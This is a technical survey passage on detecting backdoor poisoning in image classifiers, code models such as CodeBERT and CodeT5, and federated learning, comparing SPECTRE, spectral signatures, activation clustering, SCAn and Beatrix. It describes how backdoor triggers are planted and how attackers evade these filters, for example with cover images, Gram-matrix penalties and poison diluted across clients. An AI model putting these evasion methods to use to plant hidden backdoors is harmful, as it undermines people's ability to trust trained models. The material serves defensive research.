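Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the relative error of the estimated covariance is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), whatever the dimension d, if the clean data are normal and there are enough samples. The number required is on the order of d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. An activation in Hayase and colleagues' network has 4,096 coordinates, so for ε = 0.05 this comes to 6.7 billion samples, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. This is why step 1 projects the activations to k dimensions.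 Even for k = 20, the formula gives 160,000 samples, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover these experiments.

The estimator also needed tuning to work in practice. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of the earlier theory removed no outliers in many realistic cases, so they adjust the cut-off until the filter discards between 0.5ε and 1.5ε of the points. They tested it on artificial data with 5 percent outliers, including one test where the clean data had a stretched covariance. In the higher dimensions, the outliers added only about 0.0001 to the filter's error, compared with between 0.1 and 2 for the closest competing method.

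Applied to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans with artificial noise added, the filter removed most of the noise but also some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four data points. It could likewise remove legitimate but rare examples from a class, such as a few penguins in a class of birds.

### The QUE score

Whitening leaves the clean samples with roughly equal variance in all directions, but the poisoned ones may stand out in one direction or in many. Dong and colleagues devised the quantum entropy score, or QUE score, for outliers whose arrangement is unknown. SPECTRE uses a variant of it. Let Σ̃ be the average of h̃h̃ᵀ over all samples in the class, and ‖Σ̃‖ its largest eigenvalue. The score of a sample is

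τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(β(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here I is the identity matrix, Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q, and exp is the matrix exponential, which keeps a matrix's eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue x by e^x. The formula looks forbidding, but it is only a weighted average of the sample's squared positions along the eigenvectors of Σ̃. A direction with eigenvalue λ has a weight proportional to

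exp(β(λ − 1)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

A direction with the ordinary clean variance of 1 therefore has weight 1, and the top direction has weight e^β. The parameter β sets how strongly the score favours the leading directions:

- At β = 0, all directions count equally, and the score is the sample's squared length divided by k.
- As β goes to infinity, only the top direction v counts, and the score becomes (v · h̃)². This is Tran and colleagues' score, computed on whitened data.

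Hayase and colleagues use β = 4, which Dong and colleagues had recommended as a rule of thumb. The top direction then has a weight of e⁴, or about 55. If k = 50 and the other 49 directions look clean, the top direction accounts for 53 percent of the total weight, compared with 2 percent at β = 0.

The name comes from the derivation, in which Dong and colleagues looked for weights over directions that would make the weighted variance large while staying spread out. They measured the spread by the entropy that physicists use for quantum states. The exponential formula is the best compromise between the two aims.

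Both extremes can fail, as Hayase and colleagues found when they varied β against three attacks on CIFAR-10. In an attack with several pixels, each poisoned training image carries only one of them. The table gives the number of poisoned images that remained after removal:

| Attack | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 | β = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel, 500 poisoned images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
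| 2 pixels, 250 poisoned images | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| 3 pixels, 62 poisoned images | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With 500 poisoned images, the poisoned group was widely spread in many directions. This pulled the top direction 35.7 degrees away from the line between the two group means, so the top direction alone missed many poisoned images that could be detected by their lengths. With 62 poisoned images, only one direction had much signal, and the squared length obscured it by including ordinary variation in all the others. A defender doesn't know in advance which situation applies, so an intermediate β is the safer choice.

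### Choosing the number of dimensions

The number k can be too small or too large. In the worked example, k = 1 would keep the first axis and discard the only one that shows the poison. In the experiments, SPECTRE needed a k of at least 85 to catch 31 poisoned images in a two-pixel attack, though that attack succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time and hardly needed a defence. Against another attack, with 500 poisoned images, k had to be 55 or less. Hayase and colleagues attribute failures at large k to clean activations that don't behave like normally distributed data in the lesser directions, which distorts the covariance estimate.

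The defender can't choose k by counting the poisoned samples removed, since nobody has labelled them. Hayase and colleagues use a substitute:

1. Run SPECTRE with a given k and remove the suspicious samples.
2. Compute the ordinary covariance of the samples that remain.
3. Whiten the whole class with it, including the samples just removed.
4. Compute the mean QUE score of the whole class.
5. Repeat for other values of k and keep the one with the highest mean.

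If a run removes nearly all of the poison, the covariance of the remaining samples is close to the clean one, and the poisoned samples score very high when they are added back. If the run misses the poison, the covariance still includes the variance the poison adds, so whitening hides the poison again.

This worked almost as well as choosing the best k in hindsight. Across the attacks, it removed 98.2 percent of the poisoned samples on average and 87.1 percent in the worst case, compared with 98.6 and 90.3 percent for the best k. A fixed k of 20 removed 76.5 percent on average and none in the worst case, while a fixed k of 100 removed 86.8 percent on average and 4 percent in the worst case.

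### Finding the target class

The mean QUE score can also identify the target class. The defender runs the search over k for every class and picks the class with the highest score. A poisoned class should score highest because, once the filter has found the poison, some of the class's samples lie very far from the rest. Hayase and colleagues report that this method picked the correct class for every attack whose success rate was above 33 percent.

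This is an advantage over cleaning all ten classes, which removes thousands of good images. But the procedure always selects one class, so, like Tran and colleagues' algorithm, it can't be used to conclude that the data are clean. The defender also has to repeat the robust estimation for every class and every candidate k.

### Results against pixels and waves

Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network that Tran and colleagues used. In the main experiments, the attacker adds a trigger to pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". The trigger is either a single coloured pixel or a faint wave pattern across the whole image. To make detection harder, the attacker may split the poisoned images into two or three groups, give each group a different pixel or wave, and combine all the triggers in the test images. The poison then points in several directions, each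 with a weaker signature.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | After top-direction defence | After SPECTRE | Poisoned images removed by top direction | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 471 | 500 |
| 1 pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% | 103 | 249 |
| 1 pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0 | 122 |
| 3 pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 147 | 486 |
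| 3 pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% | 0 | 122 |
| 1 wave | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% | 19 | 493 |
| 2 waves | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 0.0% | 0 | 124 |

Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92.5 and 93.5 percent throughout. With 125 single-pixel images, the top-direction defence appears to have helped the attack, because it removed 187 clean deer and no poisoned images, which raised the poisoned share of the class. Chance probably played a part too, since Hayase and colleagues trained only one network for each entry. In the three-pixel attack with 125 images, the same defence again removed no poisoned images, yet attack success fell by 27 points. After SPECTRE, attack success dropped to almost zero in every row, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

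The top-direction defence's weak result is harder to reconcile with Tran and colleagues' own tests. With 250 poisoned images, it never left more than 57 of them in their tests, but it left 147 in *SPECTRE*'s. The two papers used different pairs of classes, which may account for some of the gap. The version of the older score printed in *SPECTRE* also omits the subtraction of the class mean. If the experiments followed the printed formula, the comparison may be unfair to the older method.

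Hayase and colleagues also gave every defence the true number of poisoned images. Removing somewhat more images than that seems not to harm detection, because in the three attacks they checked, the share of poison removed hardly changed once SPECTRE had removed as many images as were poisoned. Removing fewer would leave some poison behind.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

A person who checks the training set would notice trucks labelled "deer". Label-consistent attacks avoid this by poisoning only pictures that look like deer. The attacker alters each picture slightly to make it harder for the network to classify, either with a small adversarial perturbation or by blending it with another class through an image generator. The attacker then adds a small black-and-white patch in each corner. Because the deer's own features are now less useful for classification, the network learns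 to rely on the patches. At test time, the attacker adds the patches to any picture and the network labels it "deer".

SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all nine main tests of this kind, which used 62, 125 or 250 poisoned images. When the attacker used perturbations, the top-direction defence removed all the poisoned images when there were 250, but at most one when there were 125. When the attacker used the image generator, the top-direction defence removed 47 of 250 and 28 of 125. Hayase and colleagues didn't retrain the networks in these tests, but after SPECTRE's filtering a new network would have no poisoned images from which to learn the backdoor.

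With only 15 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed none of them in any of the eight pixel, wave and label-consistent attacks. This did no harm, because 15 images were too few to plant a working backdoor, and the most successful of these attacks worked 1.8 percent of the time.

### Which steps do the work?

Hayase and colleagues reran the tests with parts of the method removed. Using projection and QUE scores without whitening, they removed 131 of 250 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the whole class raised this to 203, and using the robust estimate instead raised it to 249.

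The robust estimate mattered more when there was less poison. Against 125 poisoned images in the three-pixel attack, the robust version removed 123, while the other two versions removed 0 and 37. Against 125 images with two waves, it removed 124 and the others removed none. In some cases, ordinary whitening did worse than no whitening. With 500 images and two waves, it removed 407, compared with 457 without whitening and 493 with the robust version. These results fit the argument that ordinary whitening hides part of the signal it is meant to reveal, though it evidently still helps when the clean variation is very uneven.

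### Pairs of classes where SPECTRE fails

The results above all have deer as the target class. Hayase and colleagues also tried nine other pairs of classes with one-pixel and three-pixel triggers. Against one pixel, SPECTRE did well every time, removing at least 493 of 500 poisoned images or 118 of 125. Against three pixels, the results were mixed:

| Original class → target class | Poisoned images | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after SPECTRE |
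|---|---|---|---|---|
| ship → frog | 125 | 119 | 91.8% | 0.2% |
| aeroplane → truck | 500 | 374 | 99.5% | 57.6% |
| deer → car | 125 | 0 | 53.6% | 34.6% |
| dog → cat | 125 | 1 | 53.3% | 66.8% |

*SPECTRE* claims complete removal in its abstract whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, but the last three rows are exceptions. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the poisoned and clean samples in an earlier layer, leaving little separation in the layer where they take the activations. Whitening can only amplify a difference already present in that layer, so a defender facing such an attack would have to look in a different one.

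## What other methods separate poisoned from clean activations of a class?

SPECTRE and the method of Tran and colleagues both score samples by their positions along the leading directions of a class's activations. Activation clustering and SCAn instead divide the class into two groups and test whether one is poisoned. Beatrix compares each sample with a few known clean ones, using correlations between features as well as their average values.

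### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues designed activation clustering in 2018 for a defender who has no clean data. The defender trains a network on the suspect set, records the activations of the last hidden layer, and then handles each class separately:

1. Reduce each activation to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data are as far from normally distributed as possible.
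2. Divide the class into two clusters with 2-means. This algorithm assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats until nothing changes.
3. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because 2-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of judging them:

- Compare their sizes. When 15 percent of a class was poisoned, one cluster held about 15 percent of the samples. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30.
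- Compute the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when samples lie much nearer to their own cluster than to the other. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11, and most poisoned ones between 0.13 and 0.33. But a poisoned class of warning signs scored 0.09, the same as when it was clean.
- Train a new network without one cluster, then use it to classify the samples left out. Clean samples mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from. The test divides the number that get their own label by the number that get the most common other label. This ratio never exceeded 0.13 for poisoned clusters and never fell below 3.5 for clean ones.

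The reclassification test was the most reliable, but it costs an extra round of training for each suspect cluster.

Chen and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of every class of handwritten digits. Clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.97 percent accuracy, compared with 58.6 percent when they applied the same method to raw pixels. They also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the accuracy was still 99.9 percent. Their explanation is that the network must distinguish 4s from 7s, but not 7s from 8s once those share a label.

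They also repaired a poisoned network by restoring the poisoned samples' original labels and continuing to train. This took 14 passes over those samples, compared with 80 passes over the full dataset to train a new network.

### How much poison does clustering need?

Clustering can find some poison that the top direction misses, because the independent component analysis run before it normally rescales the components to equal variance. In the earlier example, the clean variances were 25 and 0.25, and the 5 percent of samples that were poisoned lay 4 units away along the second axis. After rescaling, both axes have variance 1, and 2-means searches for the split that removes the most variance. Cutting normally distributed samples in half along the first axis removes 2/π, or 64 percent, of that axis's variance. Separating the poison along the second axis removes 0.76/1.01, or 75 percent, so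 the better split isolates the poison.

With 1 percent poison at the same distance, the second figure drops to 39 percent, and the better division splits the clean samples in half. By this calculation, the poison must add about 1.75 times the clean variance along Δ. That requires a separation of about 6 clean standard deviations at 5 percent poison and 13 at 1 percent.

These figures are rough, since real activations aren't normally distributed and 2-means can find a worse split. But they suggest that clustering works better when a large share of the class is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues didn't test it with less than 10 percent of a class poisoned. Subtle triggers are also a problem. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the two groups don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

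### SCAn and triggers that work on one class

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Demon in the Variant* that an attacker can defeat clustering by adding cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Suppose stop signs with a white square are labelled "yield", while a few speed-limit signs with the same square are still labelled "speed limit". The network then has to learn that the square means "yield" only on a stop sign, so the activation of a poisoned image depends on the sign as well as the trigger.

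In one test on traffic signs, poisoned images made up 2 percent of the training data and cover images 0.1 percent. The trigger worked on 97 percent of images from the chosen source class and 12.1 percent of images from other classes. The poisoned and clean activations overlapped when plotted along their first two principal components.

Tang and colleagues' defence, SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), treats each activation as a sum

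r = μ_t + e,

where μ_t is the same for every sample in class t and e is the variation around it. In face recognition, μ_t would represent a person's identity, and e the pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that e follows the same normal distribution in every class, with covariance S. The defender can therefore measure S on clean samples from all classes together and apply it to a class that may contain poison:

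1. Estimate S from the clean samples, alternating between the class parts and the variation that remains.
2. Divide the suspect class into two groups at random and estimate the mean of each.
3. Whiten with S, move each sample to the group with the nearer mean, and re-estimate the means. Repeat until the groups stop changing.
4. Compute J, the improvement in fit from using two means instead of one.
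5. Flag any class whose J is far above the median for all classes.

The statistic is a likelihood ratio. If μ is the mean of the whole class and μ_j the mean of the group to which a sample belongs, then J is the sum over all samples of

(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j).

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) derived SCAn's test statistic J for the case where its groups match the poisoned and clean samples exactly. For a class of n samples, J = nε(1−ε)ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ, which is n times the variance that the poison adds along Δ after whitening. SCAn therefore relies on much the same signal as SPECTRE, but estimates the covariance from clean data rather than from the suspect class.

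In the worked example, J is 0.0475 × 64, or about 3.0 per sample. A clean class would still score about 0.64 per sample because two means always fit better than one, so the last step compares classes. Whitening with the clean covariance also lowers the separation needed. Dividing poisoned from clean samples gives the better fit once the poison adds 0.64 times the clean variance, which requires a separation of about 4 standard deviations at 5 percent poison and 8 at 1 percent.

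Tang and colleagues compared activation clustering with SCAn on traffic signs, with thresholds set to catch 95 percent of poisoned classes. Against ordinary triggers, neither method flagged any clean classes. Against the attack with cover images, activation clustering flagged 77.5 percent of clean classes and SCAn flagged 0.15 percent. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 21.1 percent and zero. Tang and colleagues also report that spectral signatures fail against this attack, but they give no figures. They describe the method as using two principal components, although Tran and colleagues used one.

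The main tests used clean samples amounting to 10 percent of the dataset, though 0.3 percent was enough in a smaller test. SCAn still worked when up to 17 percent of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. It needed more clean data when the attacker targeted many classes at once, because the median across classes is then less reliable. With 1 percent clean data, it began to miss poisoned classes once there were eight triggers, each with its own target.

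The assumption that all classes vary in the same way is more doubtful. In a face dataset, the classes for people photographed both as babies and as adults scored higher than other clean classes, although still well below the poisoned ones. A class like "pets" could also score high.

### Beatrix and poison with the same mean

Activation clustering and SCAn both work only when the poisoned and clean samples have different means. Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix for attacks that make this difference small. In these attacks, a second neural network generates a different trigger for each image, so the poisoned images have no fixed pattern in common. A trigger made for one image usually does nothing on another.

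Beatrix uses the activations of a convolutional layer, which consist of several channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that measure how strongly one feature appears at each position in the image. For every pair of channels, the defender multiplies their values at each position and adds up the products. The table of these sums is called the Gram matrix.

Suppose channel A has the values 3, 1, 3, 1 at four positions in every image. Channel B has the same values in clean images but 1, 3, 1, 3 in poisoned ones. Both channels average 2 in both kinds of image, so a method that uses only the averages cannot separate the two. The Gram entry for A and B is 9 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 20 in clean images and 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 in poisoned ones.

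If an activation x has mean u and covariance S, the average of xxᵀ is uuᵀ + S. Poisoned and clean activations with the same u can therefore have different averages of xxᵀ if their S differs. Such poison would not change a client's averaged activation, however many poisoned samples the client held, so a server that receives only those averaged activations could not detect it.

The defender computes Gram matrices for some clean images of the class and finds the median of each entry and its typical deviation from that median. An entry of a new image counts as abnormal if it lies more than ten such deviations from the median, and the image's score is the average excess over all entries. Ma and colleagues also compute Gram matrices from activations raised to higher powers, which gives strong activations more weight, and found that powers up to four were enough. To decide whether a whole class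 is poisoned, they split its images by score and test whether the two groups come from the same distribution, without assuming that the distribution is normal. In their networks, about 60 percent of features failed a test of normality, which is a problem for SCAn and SPECTRE.

Their main tests used 30 clean images per class. Eight were enough to identify the poisoned class, and the method still worked when up to 5 of the 30 were poisoned. The table gives the 2022 results for finding poisoned classes as F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned classes found with the share of flagged classes that are really poisoned:

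| Trigger and dataset | Activation clustering | SCAn | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, traffic signs | 92.5% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Fixed, CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Different for each image, traffic signs | 11.1% | 36.9% | 91.1% |
| Different for each image, CIFAR-10 | 42.1% | 47.1% | 90.9% |

Beatrix has little advantage over SCAn against fixed triggers. Activation clustering's score of 11.1 percent is low mostly because of false alarms. It found 74 percent of the poisoned classes, but 94 percent of the classes it flagged were clean. The last row is based on only ten poisoned networks. Ma and colleagues did not test spectral signatures or SPECTRE.

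Ma and colleagues tested an attacker who controls training and penalises differences between the Gram matrices of poisoned and clean images. With a strong penalty on CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught only 14 percent of poisoned images at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, but the network's accuracy on clean images fell to 69.5 percent, a drop that Ma and colleagues emphasise. A penalty half as strong looks more worrying, because Beatrix caught 51.7 percent of poisoned images while clean accuracy was 89.8 percent and the attack still worked 94.6 percent of the time.

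### Choosing spectral settings for code models

Researchers have examined the settings of spectral signatures most closely in code models. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi chose the usual ten directions as a compromise between detection and computing time. They also found that the choice of activation can matter more than the number of directions. One of their models represents a program as a set of paths through its syntax tree and averages the encodings of those paths. With 5 percent poison and a fixed trigger, filtering by scores based on this average removed 17.6 percent of the poisoned samples, compared with 96.9 percent for scores based on the attention vectors, which give more weight to the paths the model uses for its prediction. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) applies the version with several directions to activations from CodeT5, a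 more recent model.

The 28 settings that Le and colleagues compared in 2025 combine three choices:

- 1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50 directions
- activations from CodeT5 or from CodeBERT, another code model
- removal of 10 or 15 percent of the data

At a 1 percent poisoning rate, even the lower removal rate discards ten samples for every poisoned one, so the good results with ten or more directions at that poisoning rate came from very heavy filtering. This filtering barely reduced the quality of the summaries.

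In the six cases where Le and colleagues judge the usual setting to fall short, attack success was on average 41.7 percentage points lower with the best setting than with the usual one. In one of these cases, 10 percent of the data carried triggers generated from a grammar, and attack success was still 99 percent with the best setting. Averaged over all settings and attacks, attack success was about 73 percent after filtering, compared with 100 percent without a defence.

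Removing 15 percent of the data instead of 10 lowered average attack success from 78 to 67 percent, although the margins of error overlap. Neither source of activations was always better. With CodeBERT, the poisoned functions that escaped detection tended to be longer than those caught, and with CodeT5 they tended to be shorter.

Le and colleagues recommend comparing settings by the share of the remaining samples that are clean, which avoids retraining a model for each setting. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the success of the defence, much higher than that of the share of poison removed. Some of this advantage must come from pooling different poisoning rates, because the two measures rank settings identically at any one poisoning rate and removal rate. A defender can't compute either measure without knowing which samples are poisoned.

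They suggest that a defender without that knowledge look at the model's test score. The clean model scored 17.7 on BLEU, a measure of how closely its summaries match the reference ones. Models trained and tested on data with 10 percent poison scored about 26, because they reproduced the attacker's fixed summary perfectly. The defender would therefore use few directions if the score is far above published results, which would suggest heavy poisoning, and many directions if the score is ordinary, which would suggest light poisoning.

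This works only if the test set is also poisoned. On clean test data, the scores changed by less than 10 percent, so a defender with a clean test set would conclude poisoning was light even when it was heavy. Using many directions by default seems reasonable, since using fewer had no clear advantage at any poisoning rate.

### The methods compared

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack, because a trigger is otherwise indistinguishable from an ordinary feature. They say that spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups in activation space. SCAn and Beatrix also need the activations to differ, but in more specific ways.

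| Method | Statistic | Clean data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Squared position along the top direction, or length along the top few | None | Poison dominates the leading directions |
| SPECTRE | QUE score after robust whitening | None | Clean activations are roughly normal |
| Activation clustering | Size, silhouette score or reclassification of two clusters | None | Poison forms its own cluster, smaller than the clean one |
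| SCAn | Likelihood ratio of two means against one | 0.3 to 10 percent of the dataset | All classes vary in the same way around their means |
| Beatrix | Deviation of Gram-matrix entries from clean medians | 8 to 30 images per class | Poison changes feature strengths or correlations |

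## How are poisoned clients found from averaged activations?

All of these methods need the activations of individual training samples, which a federated server doesn't have. *SPECTRE* proposes a version for federated learning as future work. Hayase and Oh, who co-wrote it, then developed such a version with Wang and Fanti that uses the clients' averaged activations.

The main experiments of Wang and colleagues use handwritten digits from the EMNIST dataset. Each client has about 100 images, ten of each digit. The attacker takes 7s, adds a black square of 5 × 5 pixels in the bottom right corner, and labels them "1". In a poisoned client, all ten images labelled "1" are these altered 7s, and the other 90 images are clean.

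### The filter step by step

The server trains its main model, the backbone, on the updates of all clients, including the poisoned ones. The backbone therefore learns the backdoor, as the first network does in Tran and colleagues' method. The server uses the backbone's activations to filter the clients, and trains a second model, the shadow model, on the updates of those that pass. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training*, in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, calls this scheme shadow learning.

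The filter needs to know the target class and an upper limit ᾱ on the fraction of poisoned clients in a round. It works as follows:

1. The server waits until the backbone has converged on the target class, meaning that its accuracy on training images labelled "1" changes by less than 0.05 percentage points from one round to the next.
2. Each client in the round runs its images labelled "1" through the backbone, averages their activations at the last hidden layer, and sends the server this one vector.
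3. The server finds the top k directions of the clients' vectors and keeps only the coordinates along them. Wang and colleagues use k = 32.
4. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean clients' vectors with SPECTRE's robust estimator, and whitens all the vectors with them.
5. It gives each client a QUE score, with β = 4.
6. It sets a threshold T equal to the score in place 1.5ᾱn from the top, where n is the number of clients in the round.
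7. It trains the shadow model on the updates of the clients that score below T.

The server runs the whole procedure only in the first of these rounds, as a calibration, and stores the directions, the mean, the covariance and T. In later rounds the clients send new averages, and the server only projects them, whitens them with the stored values, scores them and compares the scores with T. It calibrates again if the backbone's accuracy on the target class shifts by more than 2 percentage points, which suggests that the clients' data have changed.

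Waiting for convergence gives the backbone time to learn the trigger. It also keeps the stored values useful, because a backbone that was still changing quickly would soon produce different activations for the same images.

The server computes the weights that the QUE score gives to each direction from the vectors that have just arrived, rather than using stored weights. If the attacker switches to another trigger and the poison appears in a new direction, the score can give more weight to that direction, provided it lies within the 32 stored dimensions.

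### How many clients the threshold rejects

Tran and colleagues' method and SPECTRE both remove a fixed number of samples. The client filter rejects a fixed number of clients only in the calibration round, and afterwards the number can vary. If 15 percent of clients are poisoned and 50 take part in each round, the calibration round rejects 11. If the 7 or 8 poisoned clients have the highest scores, the threshold T falls among the clean clients' scores, with about 9 percent of them above it.

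In a later round with only 3 poisoned clients, a fixed quota of 11 would reject 8 clean ones, while the threshold would reject about 4. In a round with 12 poisoned clients, the quota would miss at least one, but the threshold could reject them all. These differences hardly matter in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, where the attacker controls the same fraction of clients in every round.

The 1.5 in step 6 becomes expensive when the attacker controls many clients. The table shows what happens in the calibration round if ᾱ equals the true fraction α:

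| Poisoned clients (α) | Clients rejected | Share of clean clients rejected, at least | Clients left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 22.5% | 8.8% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 16.7% | 62.5% |
| 35% | 52.5% | 26.9% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 67.5% | 40.9% | 32.5% |

At α = 0.45, the filter rejects about two thirds of the clients, so the shadow model learns only from the remaining third. The backbone still trains on updates from all clients.

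A server that doesn't know α and chooses a cautious limit ᾱ also rejects clean clients. With ᾱ = 0.45 and a true α of 0.15, the calibration round would reject at least 62 percent of them. Wang and colleagues set ᾱ equal to α in their experiments, so they don't measure the effect of guessing too high.

The small number of clients per round may be a bigger problem. With 50 clients, the server must estimate a covariance in 32 dimensions from 50 vectors. At α = 0.45, at most 28 of them are clean, and 28 vectors have no spread in at least five of the 32 dimensions. The estimator would therefore have to include some poisoned vectors to get an invertible covariance.

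Even at lower values of α, the stored covariance will fit the calibration clients better than later ones. If the averages are normally distributed and the server estimates the covariance from 42 clean clients, a new clean client's whitened vector will have, on average, about five times the squared length of a calibration client's. Many clean clients could then score above T. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this problem. Pooling the averages from several rounds before calibrating would reduce it, and should be safe because the backbone changes little by then.

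### What averaging does to the signal

Whether a poisoned client stands out depends on how many of its samples are poisoned and how much honest clients differ from one another. Wang and colleagues don't work this out, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

Suppose that a client has m samples with the target label and that a fraction f of them are poisoned. Along the direction of Δ, both clean and poisoned activations vary around their own means with standard deviation σ. The poison moves the client's average by f|Δ|, while the random variation in the average has a standard deviation of only σ/√m. Measured in those units, the client stands out by

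f|Δ|√m / σ.

Let |Δ| = 3σ, so that a single poisoned image lies 3 standard deviations from the clean mean, and let m = 10. If all ten images are poisoned, as in the EMNIST experiments, the client stands out by 3 × √10 ≈ 9.5 standard deviations. If only two are poisoned, it stands out by 1.9, less than the 3 for a single poisoned image. Averaging ten images makes the client easier to detect if at least four are poisoned, and harder otherwise.

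So far, we have assumed that all honest clients have the same true mean, and that their averages differ only because they hold different samples. But the true means can differ too. For example, one person may write every 1 as a plain stroke, and another may always add a flag and a base. If the clients' true means have a standard deviation of s along Δ, then their averages have a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²/m) instead of σ/√m. With s = σ and m = 10, this is 1.05σ. The client with ten poisoned images now stands out by 2.9 standard deviations, and the one with two by 0.6.

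| Share of the client's samples poisoned (f) | 10 samples, similar clients | 100 samples, similar clients | 10 samples, differing clients | 100 samples, differing clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 30 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 15 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Using more samples per client helps detection a great deal when the clients are similar, but hardly at all when they differ. For example, averaging over more of a person's handwritten digits doesn't remove the effect of that person's handwriting.

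The same limit appears in the theory of learning from untrusted sources. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider sources that each supply a batch of k samples. A fraction ε of the sources are malicious and can supply anything, while the honest ones draw from distributions that differ from a common one by at most η. The best possible estimate of the common distribution has an error of order

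η + ε/√k,

even with infinitely many sources. With 10 percent of the sources malicious, going from one sample per source to 100 reduces the second term from 0.1 to 0.01. But if honest sources differ by 0.05, the error stays around 0.05 at best.

Qiao and Valiant's algorithms are slow, and the faster of the two requires honest sources to be identical. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019), which lists federated learning among its applications, gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, allows honest sources to differ slightly, and works for any malicious fraction below one half. Both papers are about estimating a distribution, which is easier than identifying the malicious sources because a source that looks almost honest does little harm to the estimate, although such a client can still help plant a backdoor.

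### How an attacker can dilute the poison

An attacker who can choose the clients' data can make a poisoned client harder to detect by adding clean images to the average. If the client adds 90 clean 1s to its ten triggered 7s, it stands out by 3.0 standard deviations instead of 9.5, assuming honest clients are alike and also hold 100 images of the class. It still trains on the same ten poisoned images, but they make up a smaller part of its update.

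An attacker with many clients can also make the poison harder for this filter to detect by poisoning each client lightly. By the mixture formula, poisoned clients add α(1−α)f²|Δ|² to the variance of the clients' averages along Δ. When honest clients are alike, the clean variance is σ²/m. With ten images per client, |Δ| = 3σ and 15 percent of the clients fully poisoned, the poison adds 11.5 times the clean variance. Spreading the same number of poisoned images over 45 percent of the clients reduces f to one third, and the poison then adds only 2.5 times the clean variance.

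The filter will also reject honest clients with few samples more often than it should, because it treats all averages alike, however many samples are behind them. If most clients have ten images of the digit 1 and an honest client has only one, the random variation in that client's average is √10, or about 3.2, times as large as for the others.

Averaging does make the data better suited to SPECTRE's covariance estimator because, by the central limit theorem, averages of many independent samples are closer to normally distributed than the samples are. However, the differences between clients can still follow any distribution.

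### Averaging over other things

Wang and colleagues compare shadow learning with two simpler uses of SPECTRE. In R-SPECTRE (R for representation), the server applies SPECTRE to the clients' averaged activations for the target class in every round. It rejects the clients with the highest scores and trains a single model on the rest. G-SPECTRE does the same with gradients. Each client sends the average gradient over its samples with the target label, which describes how a small change in each weight would change the model's error on those samples.

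Gradient vectors are much longer than activation vectors. ResNet-18, which Wang and colleagues use for photographs, has about 11 million weights but only 512 units in its last hidden layer. Gradients also shrink once the model fits the samples well, so they may carry less information late in training, when the backdoor is strongest.

A weakness of R-SPECTRE is that it takes activations from the same model its filter protects. If the filter works well, the model learns the trigger poorly, so the poisoned clients' averages shift less. Shadow learning avoids this by taking activations from the unprotected backbone.

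The averages can also cover fewer or more samples than in the standard filter. In Wang and colleagues' sample-level version, clients send the activation of each target-class sample separately, and the server removes individual samples. This version is essentially the original SPECTRE, and it loses the privacy that averaging provides.

In the user-level version, each client sends one average over all its samples, regardless of label. The server doesn't need to know the target class, but the signal is weaker. In the illustration, ten poisoned images among 100 move the average by 0.3σ. If every client has the same number of images of each digit, the poisoned client still stands out by 3.0 standard deviations, compared with 9.5 when only the target class is averaged.

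But if clients hold different mixes of digits, those differences can easily hide the poison. If the mean activations of 1s and 8s are 10σ apart, an honest client with ten more 1s and ten fewer 8s than usual has an average 1σ from the typical one. This is more than three times the shift from ten poisoned images.

### When the target class is unknown

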